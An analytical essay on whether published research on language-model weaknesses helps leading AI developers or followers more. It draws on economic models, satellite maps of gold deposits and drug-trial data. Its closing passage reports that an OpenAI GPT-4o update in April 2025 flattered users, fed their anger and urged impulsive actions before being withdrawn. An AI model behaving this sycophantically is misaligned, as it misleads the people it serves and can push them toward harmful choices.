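# Who gains when AI model weaknesses are made public: leading developers or followers

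## Published weaknesses, leading developers and followers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can prove theorems and write working software, but they still regularly fail at certain tasks, including some that are trivial for a person, like counting the mugs in a photograph. Describing such failures has become a large branch of AI research. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched nearly 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and found 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models. By the first quarter of 2025, such papers made up more than 30% of the language-model papers in the collection.

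Anyone can read published research on model weaknesses, including AI developers, and people disagree about who gains from it. Some argue that leading developers already know most of what it reports, while followers learn about weaknesses without having to find them themselves. Others reply that leading developers miss a good deal, that followers can't use much of what they read, and that the main beneficiaries are policymakers, users and safety researchers, who don't build models.

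A weakness is a kind of task or situation in which a model regularly fails. A single wrong answer doesn't count, because it may never happen again. Regular failures recur on new questions and often appear in other companies' models too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, sorts 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models according to their cause. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically four in five of those models failed for the same reason. If that holds beyond pictures, much of a careful account of one company's model also applies to its rivals' models.

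### Leaders, followers and open weights

A leading developer, or leader, is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability available at the time. In early December 2026, the leaders were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is so close that the order depends on settings. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at maximum effort but only ties for first at a lower setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon performs about as well as both on at least one well-known test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The best models of all three companies score between 97% and 100% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

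These rankings cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that the companies may have stronger models in-house. They may therefore know about failures in the next generation that no outsider can test.

A follower is a company whose best models trail the leaders'. Two examples are Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon, which released its Ergo model on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly three months behind and Ergo roughly six.

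Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines weights as open when people can download them and run the model locally. Anyone who has the weights can also modify the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Fable 5.2 and Astra, by contrast, stay on machines that their developers control, and customers use them by sending requests.

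A follower may keep its weights private, and a leader may release the weights of a small model but not those of its best one. People still often use "follower" and "open-weight developer" interchangeably, because the best open-weight models come from followers. The distinction matters to the dispute because a follower with closed weights improves only its own product when it repairs a weakness, while a follower with open weights gives everyone a better model to download, including people likely to misuse it.

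### What a published account contains

A characterization is a published account of a weakness. It can contain test questions, scores, an analysis of causes and a suggested remedy, though many contain only one or two of these. Humanity's First Exam, a test that Google researchers published on 24 November 2026, covers all four, some more fully than others.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put the most work into the questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from social-media posts in which users showed off elementary mistakes by new models, and expanded these into 500 pilot questions. They sorted the pilot questions into 23 narrow abilities, such as doing simple arithmetic or obeying an instruction that forbids something, then wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got it wrong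 at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain, easy to answer without special knowledge, and startling for a top model to get wrong. One question they kept shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, at least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so "easy for people" should be read with some caution. The best models score slightly higher.

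Those models get 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. To test whether a model gets easy questions right every time, the researchers asked each question four times and gave credit for a family of four questions only when all sixteen answers were correct. Under that rule, the five best of 18 models averaged 85.8%. Astra scored highest at 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

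It's worth doing a small calculation with these scores. Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Suppose it had the same chance of success on every question and its slips were independent. Then it would get sixteen in a row right with probability

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70,$$

or about 70% of the time. It actually did so for 92.4% of families. The errors must therefore bunch up: Astra gets most families right nearly every time and stumbles repeatedly on a few. That is the pattern of a weakness rather than of random carelessness, and a developer could spot it from the scores alone, before anyone has explained it.

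The five best models reached 100% when the researchers counted success at least once in several tries. So these models can do the tasks, but not consistently. A developer that reads this has reason to try to make an existing ability dependable before teaching a model a new one.

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, meaning that the model misread the picture. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the two biggest components were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The 73% depends partly on the make-up of the test, since 316 of the 544 questions (58%) come with an image, but pictures still cause more than their share of the errors. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped a good deal on text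 and symbols but far less on pictures, as one would expect if the model misreads the picture at the start and then reasons from that misreading.

These percentages show where the models fail, but not why training left them bad at counting or what kind of training would make them good at it.

The exam is least useful on remedies. Its finding about longer reasoning is relevant, because longer reasoning is a remedy that any developer would try early. It looks worth the money for text, but developers now know to expect little from it for pictures, which may save somebody an experiment. Other publications offer more on remedies. Kostikova and colleagues read a sample of 445 papers by hand and found that 277 discussed a limitation. Of those, 169 mentioned it only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. So in a fair part of the literature, the weakness is published together with a proposed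 fix.

Google, a leading developer, published these weaknesses itself, whereas the usual worry is about accounts by outsiders. It tested its rivals' models alongside its own and released a ranking that put OpenAI first. Its researchers wrote the original questions in May and June, so Google could study the failures for about five months before anyone else read about them. Google also learned from the public. The project grew out of users' public complaints, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM* invites people to send in more everyday questions that models still get wrong. The hackathon suggests that Google was not sure it knew all its models' failures.

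### The argument in four premises

The case against publishing runs from a paper about counting mugs to the pace of competition between AI companies, and it needs several steps to get there. Written out, they are:

1. Leaders already know their models' weaknesses.
2. Followers do not know them and could not cheaply find them out.
3. Knowing a weakness goes far towards repairing it.
4. A narrower gap between leaders and followers makes the race between them worse.

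If all four premises hold, publishing a weakness mostly helps followers, the gap between them and leading developers shrinks, and the world is worse off. Someone who rejects any one of the premises can reject the conclusion, but that alone doesn't show that publishing does good.

The claim that leading developers already know about published weaknesses sounds plausible because they have large research staffs, private tests and many users who complain. But a company may have a failure on file along with hundreds of others and nobody working on it. If a widely read paper makes that failure a priority, the leader gains even though no one there learned a new fact. If leaders gain as well as followers, it is unclear whether the gap between them widens or narrows.

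Every company can test its own models, so how much a follower gains from publication depends on how much work it saves. The raw material for Google's exam was freely available on social media, and the effort went into sorting, writing and checking with human raters. If a follower could have done that work itself in a few weeks, the publication saves it only those few weeks. The premise that publication saves followers effort is strongest for weaknesses that take unusual skill or a great deal of computing to pin down.

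A developer that knows about a weakness may still not repair it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay on simple tasks that language models get wrong, predicts that the big companies might fix those particular tasks as soon as they read about them, but says that later success on the same tasks would be no evidence of general progress. A developer can train a model on the published examples until it passes them, and the underlying fault may remain. For example, models are well known to be bad at counting objects in pictures, yet in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception with 2,876 questions, eight models from several companies all failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions in each of three runs. At least in this case, developers have known about a weakness without getting far in repairing it.

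A narrower gap between leading developers and followers raises two worries that people often confuse. The first is that dangerous capabilities may spread too soon. In December 2026, commenting on news of AI-driven advances in code-breaking, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that some new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed models held by American firms did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before the same ability is available as a free download. The second worry is that leaders may rush, since a developer with a rival three months behind may be less willing to delay a release for more safety testing. Some people fear a wide gap more, because it leaves a great deal of power with two or three companies.

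The premises may well hold for one weakness and fail for another. On ARC-AGI-3, the leaders' best models get almost everything right, while ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. A new account of why models fail those games could hardly help the leaders' best models but might help DeepSeek or Meta a lot. Visual perception, which *HumanSightBench* splits into 21 abilities, looks different. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of 6.2, ranks first outright in 11 of them, but Qwen-3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranks first outright in five and beats Astra at perceiving colour. OpenAI usually leads, but it has something to learn about visual perception.

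Who gains may also depend on how much is published. Google published 112 of its 544 questions and kept the other 432 private so that no developer could train on them. If it had released the full set with answers, any developer could have trained a model on every question. A follower who saw only the scores would have learned that the best models get easy questions wrong, but not that the difficulty lies mostly in the pictures.

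## How much a published weakness is worth to each developer

A developer can read about a weakness for the first time and still get nothing out of it. Its own models may not have the weakness, its engineers may not be able to repair it, or the repair may be worth very little. The marginal value of a publication is what it adds for a developer beyond what that developer already knows or would soon have found out. For a single weakness it comes to roughly

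$$(1-k)\times s\times r\times v.$$

Here $k$ is the chance that the developer already knows the weakness in usable detail, $s$ is the chance that its own models share it, $r$ is the chance that the developer can repair it after reading about it, and $v$ is the value of the repair. The formula starts with $1-k$ because a developer can only learn what it doesn't know. The definition of $k$ specifies usable detail because a company that knows only that its model is bad at pictures doesn't yet know what to repair.

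### An example with invented numbers

Suppose outsiders publish accounts of 100 weaknesses, all of which are present in both a leader's and a follower's models. The leader already knows 90 of them, and the follower knows 30. The leader can repair 60% of the weaknesses it reads about, and the follower can repair 30%. Each repair is worth 10 points to the company that makes it.

Of the 100 published weaknesses, ten are new to the leader, which repairs six and gains 60 points, or 0.6 per published weakness. Seventy are new to the follower, which repairs 21 and gains 210 points, or 2.1 per published weakness. The follower repairs new weaknesses at half the leader's rate but gains three and a half times as much, because seven times as many are new to it.

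If the follower can repair only 5% of the weaknesses it reads about, its gain drops to 0.35 per weakness, and the leader gains more from the same publications.

| | $k$ | $s$ | $r$ | $v$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Follower that repairs 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Follower that repairs 5% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.35 |

The two companies gain equally when $0.7\times 1\times r\times 10=0.6$, which gives $r\approx 0.086$. The follower therefore gains more if it can repair about one weakness in eleven, a seventh of the leader's rate. This low threshold supports the case of people who worry about publication.

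But the result is just as sensitive to how many weaknesses the leader already knows. If the leader knows 65 of the 100 instead of 90, it learns of 35 new ones and repairs 21, so it gains as much from publication as the better follower, which knows only 30. The case against publishing depends on leaders already knowing nearly all of their models' weaknesses.

The value of a repair can also differ between developers. A leader with many more customers may earn more from the same improvement, and it would gain as much as the better follower if each repair were worth 35 points to it. This difference matters when comparing profits, but not when comparing what the models can do, because $v$ then measures capability, which doesn't depend on the number of customers.

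A developer's absolute gain is how much it improves, and its relative gain is how much it improves compared with its rivals. The follower that repairs 30% gains 2.1 and closes the gap by 1.5. The follower that repairs 5% gains 0.35 but falls 0.25 further behind. The absolute gain matters more for dangerous uses of open-weight models, because a more capable model can do more harm even if the leaders have also improved. The relative gain matters more for the worry that leaders will rush.

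The formula leaves out the effect of publicity on weaknesses a company already knew about. If publicity raises the chance of repairing those by ten percentage points, the leader, which knew of 90, makes nine extra repairs worth 90 points, more than it gained from the weaknesses it hadn't known about. The follower makes three extra repairs. The leader now gains 1.5 points per published weakness and the follower 2.4, so the follower catches up by 0.9 points per weakness instead of 1.5.

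The right value of $r$ is the leader's chance of repairing the weaknesses it missed, which may be quite different from its usual success rate. The missed weaknesses aren't a random sample. They may be odd ones that its staff never thought to test, and those could be unusually easy or unusually hard to repair.

### Outgrown, unrepaired and short-lived weaknesses

Sometimes a published weakness no longer exists, or never did. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how experts audited six physics benchmarks and found faults in all of them, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. After the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every benchmark when it had four tries at each. The auditors removed the faulty questions from four of the benchmarks, so the scores before and after don't cover quite the same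 questions. But the model had often solved the removed questions, so they weren't simply the ones it found hard.

For a model like that, $s$ is close to zero, and an account of its poor physics is worth almost nothing to its developer. It could even do harm if engineers spent weeks looking for a fault that was really in the test, and the formula ignores that loss. A follower whose models do fail at physics could still learn from the same account if the test is sound enough to show where they fail.

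The other extreme is a weakness that every developer's models have and no developer has repaired. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. None of the six models solved any of the five tangled-loop puzzles. If no developer knows how to repair a weakness, $r$ is zero for all of them, and none gains immediately from its publication, whether or not they already knew about it.

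Such scores are not a direct measure of $r$, however, because they don't distinguish a weakness the developer can't repair from one the developer never noticed. The long-standing trouble with counting objects in pictures is better evidence of a low $r$. $r$ can also change. Once someone discovers how to repair a weakness, an old report of it may become valuable, first to whichever company has the method.

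Many weaknesses would soon be found anyway, so publishing them only gets them repaired sooner. Suppose a repair is worth 10 points, spread evenly over the ten months a model is on sale. If both companies would have found the weakness within a month, publication brings the repair forward by at most a month, so $v$ is at most 1 instead of 10. At $v = 1$, the better follower's gain falls from 2.1 to 0.21 and the leader's from 0.6 to 0.06.

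Usually the delays would differ. If the leader would have needed one month and the follower six, the leader still gains 0.06, but the follower gains $0.7\times 0.3\times 6=1.26$. So publication helps a follower most with weaknesses that it would have been slow to find. A developer that publishes its own findings months after making them, as Google did with Humanity's First Exam, may save itself no time by publishing.

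### Why companies keep failures to themselves

Followers would know more if leaders told them what had gone wrong, but companies seldom tell their rivals. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) explains why with a model of two firms and two lines of research.

The risky line of research may lead to a large prize, such as a valuable drug, or to a dead end worth nothing. The safe line is certain to lead to a smaller prize. The risky line is the better bet at first, so both firms start there. One firm makes discoveries faster than the other, and whoever reaches a prize first takes all of it. Each firm sees its rival's successes, because the rival patents them, but can't see which line the rival is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

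A firm that hits a dead end switches to the safe line and says nothing. If it spoke up, its rival would switch too, and they would compete for the smaller prize. The working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu (2013), gives the value to firm $n$ of competing for that prize as

$$\frac{\lambda_n}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\rho}\,(\pi-c),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the rates at which the slower and the faster firm make discoveries, $\rho$ is the discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize and $c$ is the expected cost of research per discovery. If the slower firm keeps quiet, it has the safe line to itself until the faster firm also hits the dead end. That multiplies the value by

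$$1+\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\rho}.$$

Akcigit and Liu used drug industry figures, with discovery rates of 2.6% and 6.5% a month and a discount rate of 0.4%. With these figures, hiding a failure makes the safe line of research worth about 68% more to the slower firm, but only about 26% more to the faster firm, which has less to fear from a slow competitor. The weaker firm therefore has the stronger motive to hide a failure.

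When firms don't disclose their failures, their rivals waste time repeating them. In the drug example, the slower firm spends an average of 9.6 months per contest on a line of research that its rival already knows won't work, and the faster firm spends 11.4. The faster firm wastes more time because it continues until it gets its own result, while the slower firm gives up after 36 months without news. By then, the slower firm's estimate of the chance that the risky line is good has fallen from 17% to below 6%, since its faster rival would probably have announced something if the line were good. Sometimes the slower firm abandons a line that would have succeeded.

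Together the two firms spend 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 if they shared what they knew. Even if the safe prize is worth only one dollar more than it costs to win, hiding dead ends destroys 12% of the value the firms could have created together, because each firm would rather protect its chance at the dollar than save its rival years of work. Akcigit and Liu don't suggest that a solution based on payments is practical, but they show that a mediator could persuade both firms to report dead ends by having the rival pay for each report. When one dollar is at stake, payments of 50 and 20 cents would be enough.

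In AI, the closest thing to a dead end is a failed attempt to fix a weakness. Outside researchers aren't competing with the developers, so they have no reason to keep such failures secret. A small example is the finding that longer reasoning does little to help models answer questions about pictures. If the drug example is any guide, such reports can save a strong company as much wasted work as they save a weak one. But the firms in the model start from the same position, whereas a leading AI developer may have got past a follower's dead ends a year ago, in which case the report saves the leader no work.

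### When the worse-informed firm wins

*Startups and Upstarts*, a working paper by Awaya and Krishna (2019), describes a race in which the firm that knows less is more likely to win. An established firm and a startup compete for one patent, and neither is sure that the invention is possible. Each receives a private hint, and the established firm's hint is more reliable. The firms are otherwise equal in skill and costs. Either may quit at any time, but quitting is permanent and visible to the rival.

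As an invented example, suppose the invention has an even chance of being possible, the established firm's hint is right 90% of the time, the startup's is right 60% of the time, and research is worth its cost as long as the chance of feasibility is above 12%. If the established firm gets a bad hint, it puts the chance at 10% and quits at once, and the startup infers that the hint was bad. If the startup's own hint was also bad, it puts the chance at about 7% and quits too. If its own hint was good, it puts the chance at about 14% and carries on alone. The established firm would also have wanted to carry on if it had known about the startup's good hint, but finding out would have meant running losses for too long.

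With any other combination of hints, both firms leave at the same time if neither has succeeded. The only case where they leave at different times favours the startup, so the startup wins more often and earns more on average. Awaya and Krishna prove that this is the only equilibrium when the established firm's information is much better than the startup's.

Each firm in the model still does better when its own hint becomes more reliable, so a follower would benefit from learning something useful. If firms can't see each other quit, the effect disappears and the better-informed firm earns more. AI companies rarely announce that they have given up on a repair, so the effect is probably weak in their case.

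Developers do learn from watching each other, though. When a weakness disappears from a leader's new model, followers can see that a fix is possible, even if nobody has published the method. That may persuade a follower to keep working on a problem it would otherwise have dropped.

### Using what others publish

In the invented example, the follower's gain ranged from 2.1 to 0.35 depending only on how good the follower was at repairs. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) offers an explanation for that skill. Cohen and Levinthal use the term for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows about the subject, and that companies gain much of this knowledge by doing their own research. In one of their examples, students who already knew the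 programming language Pascal learned Lisp, another language, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp.

A company's own research experience helps it use published information a great deal when that information is complicated or wasn't written with the company's needs in mind. Experience makes no difference when anyone can use the information without special expertise.

Accounts of model weaknesses vary a lot in how easily developers can use them. A file of correct training examples would be fairly easy to use, and a follower might do almost as well with it as a leader. A finding that most errors come from misreading pictures is harder to use, because the developer still has to work out which part of its training caused the errors and how to fix it. The same follower could have a high $r$ for the file and an $r$ near zero for the finding.

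Cohen and Levinthal also expect companies in fast-moving fields to need more research staff to keep up. This is a burden because the literature on language models' limitations is so large. A company with too little expertise may not realise what it is missing, since it takes some knowledge of a subject to see that more would be useful.

Cohen and Levinthal's evidence comes from 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers between 1975 and 1977. They couldn't observe learning directly, so they looked at research budgets. If companies do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder for a company to use than applied science, which is closer to its needs. Research spending rose more with the importance of basic sciences to an industry than with the importance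 of applied sciences. Computer science, an applied field, was the exception, and they suggest that its rapid progress made it hard to absorb. The pattern fits the theory, but companies could have other reasons to spend more where basic science matters, such as the research taking longer.

Free information can also change how much research a company does. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed that leaks to competitors can encourage research, because a company needs research skill to exploit what its rivals reveal. The traditional view was that leaks discourage research, because a company can't keep the benefits. But a follower that sees a steady stream of useful diagnoses may hire more people who can act on them, which would raise its $r$.

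### Satellite maps and gold

The best measurement of who gains from public information comes from gold mining. In 1972 NASA's Landsat satellites began photographing the Earth's land surface, and the US government sold the pictures to anyone for about $10 to $50 each. Geologists found that the pictures showed large faults in the rock, along which minerals often occur. Large mining companies had already been paying for aerial surveys, but many small ones had gone without.

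Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, found that mapping a region with NASA's Landsat satellites nearly doubled its rate of significant gold discoveries and raised new entrants' share of discoveries from about 10% to 25%.

To establish this, Nagaraj relied on chance delays in mapping, which occurred because the satellites' tape recorders often failed early and clouds hid some regions for years. A simple comparison of mapped and unmapped regions wouldn't have been enough, because NASA might have photographed the most promising regions first. An earlier version of the study, Nagaraj (2015), *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, divides the land into 9,493 blocks, one for each Landsat picture, and follows them from 1950 to 1990, a period in which companies made 740 significant discoveries. Nagaraj compared the change in each block's discovery rate after its first picture with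 the change in blocks not yet photographed. He did the same for the first picture with less than 30% cloud, since geologists can do little with a cloudier one.

Blocks that NASA mapped early and blocks that it mapped late had similar discovery records before 1972. The extra discoveries began about seven years after a clear picture arrived, which is roughly how long exploration takes. As a further check, Nagaraj used a region's usual cloudiness to predict when it would get a clear picture, since clouds delay pictures but have no obvious connection with gold in the ground. This method produced a much larger estimate, that discoveries were about 6.5 times as likely, but Nagaraj allows that cloudiness may not be a clean test, so the doubling is the safer estimate.

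According to the 2015 version, the maps raised the chance of a discovery in a given block and year by about 0.12 percentage points for established companies and 0.04 for small ones, so established companies made about three of every four extra discoveries. But small companies gained far more relative to where they had started, with discoveries rising by a factor of 5.8, compared with 1.7 for established companies.

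So small companies caught up by share but fell further behind by number of discoveries. Comparisons of AI models can disagree in the same way. If a follower's test score rises from 10% to 30% while the leader's rises from 50% to 80%, the follower's score has tripled, but the gap has grown by ten percentage points. Anyone who claims that a publication narrowed or widened the gap should say which comparison they mean.

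The result counts against the idea that well-informed companies gain little from public information. Established miners had their own maps but still made most of the extra discoveries. One likely reason is that they had the money to follow up. Early exploration cost about $2 million per project a year, and building a mine could cost $1.5 billion.

The gains also depended on local laws and institutions. Nagaraj ranked regions by how well these supported mining. In the best third, small companies' discoveries rose by a factor of 15 and established companies' by 6.6. In the worst third, established companies still gained, but small ones made fewer discoveries than before, perhaps because they had gone to look in better-governed places. The rankings are a rough guide because they come from a 2014 survey, decades after the mapping. But they suggest that small companies needed supportive laws and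 institutions as well as a map, and followers in AI may likewise need more than a published description of a weakness to benefit from it.

### What drug companies learn from failed trials

An account of a weakness describes a failure rather than an opportunity, which is what a gold map shows. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,637 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014 to study how companies respond to failures. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. When a company announces that it has stopped a project, its competitors benefit from having one fewer rival, but they also learn that their own drug may have the same problem.

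Krieger looked at what competitors did in the six months or so after a drug's failure was announced. If the failed drug acted on the same biological target and treated the same disease, the rate at which they dropped their own projects more than doubled. If it acted on the same target but treated a different disease, the rate rose by about 17%. If it treated the same disease in a different way, the rate didn't change on average. Krieger compared these projects with others of the same age aimed at the same disease. Competitors hadn't begun to drop projects before the announcements, which makes a common cause behind all the failures less likely.

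In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a drug of the same type, citing the failure of a competitor's trial, and Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three such trials.

In the formula's terms, these companies were estimating $s$, the chance that their own product shared a rival's problem. They took the news more seriously when the rival's technology was closer to their own. Language models seem to share many weaknesses, since *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that most models that failed a task failed it for the same reason. The drug data also show a sign of $k$. Companies in the last stage of trials reacted less to every kind of failure, presumably because they had already learned more from their own tests.

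Krieger estimates that learning from competitors redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. But the study can't show that companies were right to drop projects. Dropping a project also takes no repair skill, while a developer that reads about a weakness still has to fix it.

Other research suggests that failures also help people design new drugs. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* found that later inventors cite the patents of failed projects more often than patents without any clinical or preclinical information, though less often than those of successful projects. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that novel drug candidates are more likely than minor variations to inspire successful drugs later. If accounts of model weaknesses work in the same way, an account of a new weakness should be worth much more, to leaders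 and followers alike, than another paper on a familiar one such as miscounting.

### Gold mines, patents and model repairs

Every developer can make the same repair to its model, whereas a gold deposit goes to whichever company finds it first. Both theoretical models assume that the winner takes everything, as with gold, and drug patents create a similar situation. But a leader that repairs its model's counting doesn't stop a follower from doing so a month later, so publication can improve all the models without changing their ranking. Publication may also make the repair less profitable, since customers won't pay extra for a model that counts correctly if every model does. Measured in money, $v$ then shrinks as more companies make the repair, while the gain in capability stays the same.

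AI followers aren't much like small mining companies, either. Amazon is a follower with plenty of money and engineers, so its $r$ may be close to a leader's. If it struggles to use a published account, lack of funds is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison fits better for a young developer with little computing power, or a university group that works on someone else's open-weight model.

The biggest difference between gold exploration and AI may be speed. Gold companies took about seven years to turn the maps into discoveries, but the gold was still there to find. AI changes much faster, and by the time a follower has spent a year turning a published account into a fix, its next model may no longer have the weakness.

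## Whether leading developers already know their models' weaknesses

How much a leading developer gains from published weaknesses depends heavily on what share of them it already knows. Nobody outside the companies can measure that share, but several failures from 2025 and 2026 left a public record of what OpenAI and Anthropic knew and when.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A company can know about a weakness in four ways. Its staff may have seen the failure, decided it was important enough to work on, understood its cause, or learned how to fix it.

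If a model miscounts mugs in photographs, the company can learn of the failure from just a few user complaints. To rank it, the company must decide whether counting deserves engineers' time ahead of, say, a fault in the coding agent. To understand the cause, staff must find out whether the model takes in the picture badly or saw too few counting examples in training. They know how to fix the problem once they have a method that works on new photographs. The company doesn't have to learn these things in a fixed order. For example, it can undo a bad update by restoring the old version before anyone understands what went wrong.

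People who say that leaders already know about a weakness usually mean that leaders have seen it, but the $k$ in the formula counts only what leaders know in usable detail. A leader may have seen 95 of 100 failures but understand the causes of only 40. It would then gain much more from an analysis of causes than from another list of failures.

### What leaders can see

Leaders have far more chances to see a failure than outsiders do. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 100,000, and each person has one conversation a week. Users then run into the failure about 5,000 times a week, whereas a test of 1,000 questions would catch it with a probability of only

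$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000}\approx 0.01.$$

An outsider running a small test would almost certainly miss a rare failure. The model's developer has many examples of it in its recorded conversations, but staff will notice only if users complain or someone searches those conversations.

Leaders also test their models extensively before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes large sets of questions on mathematics, coding and chat, long sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model, and trials with a small number of users. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also has people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the company's tests of the model, includes similar expert testing, a survey of staff, and examples of how the model falls short of the company's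 own research scientists and engineers. Those scientists and engineers use the model heavily for coding, so they come across its capability weaknesses in their daily work.

Leading developers can also learn about weaknesses by testing rivals' models. In August 2025, Bursa's *Anthropic blochează accesul OpenAI la modelul Claude, invocând încălcarea termenilor de utilizare* reported, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its tools and compared it with its own models at coding, writing and safety. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow comparisons and safety tests. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry. A leader that finds a failure in a rival's model can then look for it in its own. Public leaderboards provide still more data.

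Leading developers don't publish some of what they learn about their models' weaknesses. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, cites a former OpenAI employee who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. It also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers there said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A former policy researcher at OpenAI found it much harder to publish work on a problem without a solution, which would include a weakness that hasn't been fixed. The published literature therefore probably understates what leading developers have seen.

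According to the same essay, breakthroughs spread informally between companies, which favours those whose staff live near each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, while Moonshot AI is in Beijing. This evidence is thin and mostly concerns safety research. One OpenAI researcher said that the company publishes most of its work on extreme risks, and Anthropic staff said they were generally free to publish if they had time.

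### Whether outsiders have anything to add

Some people argue that outsiders can't tell leading developers anything new about their models' weaknesses. In their view, these companies are immensely rich, employ some of the best researchers in the world, and do internal work well ahead of what the public sees. If an outsider has an idea about what holds language models back, someone at the companies has already had it and has either tried it or has a team working on it. The outsider is also probably wrong and will have few readers. They conclude that people should feel free to speculate in public about the limits of language models, which will help everyone else understand the technology better.

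The case against publishing starts from the premise that leading developers already know their models' weaknesses. The same premise also serves as a defense of publishing, because a paper can't speed up leaders who already know about the weaknesses it describes.

Critics of this view argue that posting an idea is worthwhile only when it may be right and may influence someone, so an author should consider what happens in that case, including if the person influenced works for an AI company. It's also risky to count on going unread, since a company can now have a language model search the internet for overlooked ideas.

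They also argue that a large company has a limited number of people and can fully commit to only a few lines of research. People who work together tend to form the same opinions about which problems are promising. Research fields follow fashions, partly because some subjects are easier to publish on, and specialists can lose sight of what lies outside their specialty. Companies know about these habits and try to correct for them, but they probably don't always succeed.

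Public discussion can then affect what researchers choose to work on. A researcher at a leading company may have often heard that models need better long-term memory. This is one of dozens of possible obstacles, so a single essay is unlikely to change her plans. But if people argue about memory on social media for months, she and her colleagues may give it a little more of their time. In terms of the four kinds of knowledge, she would learn nothing new about the failure from the essays, but she would rank it higher. Users' complaints had a similar effect at Google, where they led to Humanity's First Exam.

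The effect depends on whether the discussion is right. A fashionable but mistaken diagnosis could lead engineers to work on the wrong problem. But a correct diagnosis of a deep problem could help leaders more than anyone else. Suppose that language models can never reach human-level general ability, and that the leaders don't believe this. An outsider who convinced them would save them years of work on an approach they have invested in more than any follower has.

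A more ambitious argument applies to people who think AI companies are making a dangerous mistake by pushing ahead. These critics must believe they are right about something in AI that the companies have wrong. That suggests their picture of how AI works is better in at least some respects. A better picture should produce some better ideas, including ideas for making models more capable. So the critics should expect to have at least a few useful ideas that the companies lack, and should be careful about posting them.

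It is doubtful that critics who judge the danger correctly will therefore have good ideas about capability. Two people can agree about how a language model works and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A company may also share its critics' fears but carry on because it expects its rivals to do so. And someone may understand why a very powerful system would be hard to control without knowing why a current one miscounts mugs. The argument is more convincing for critics who disagree with developers about the models' limits. It also claims only that outsiders will have a few good ideas, which is plausible given that there are thousands of researchers.

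### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and published an account of what its tests had missed.

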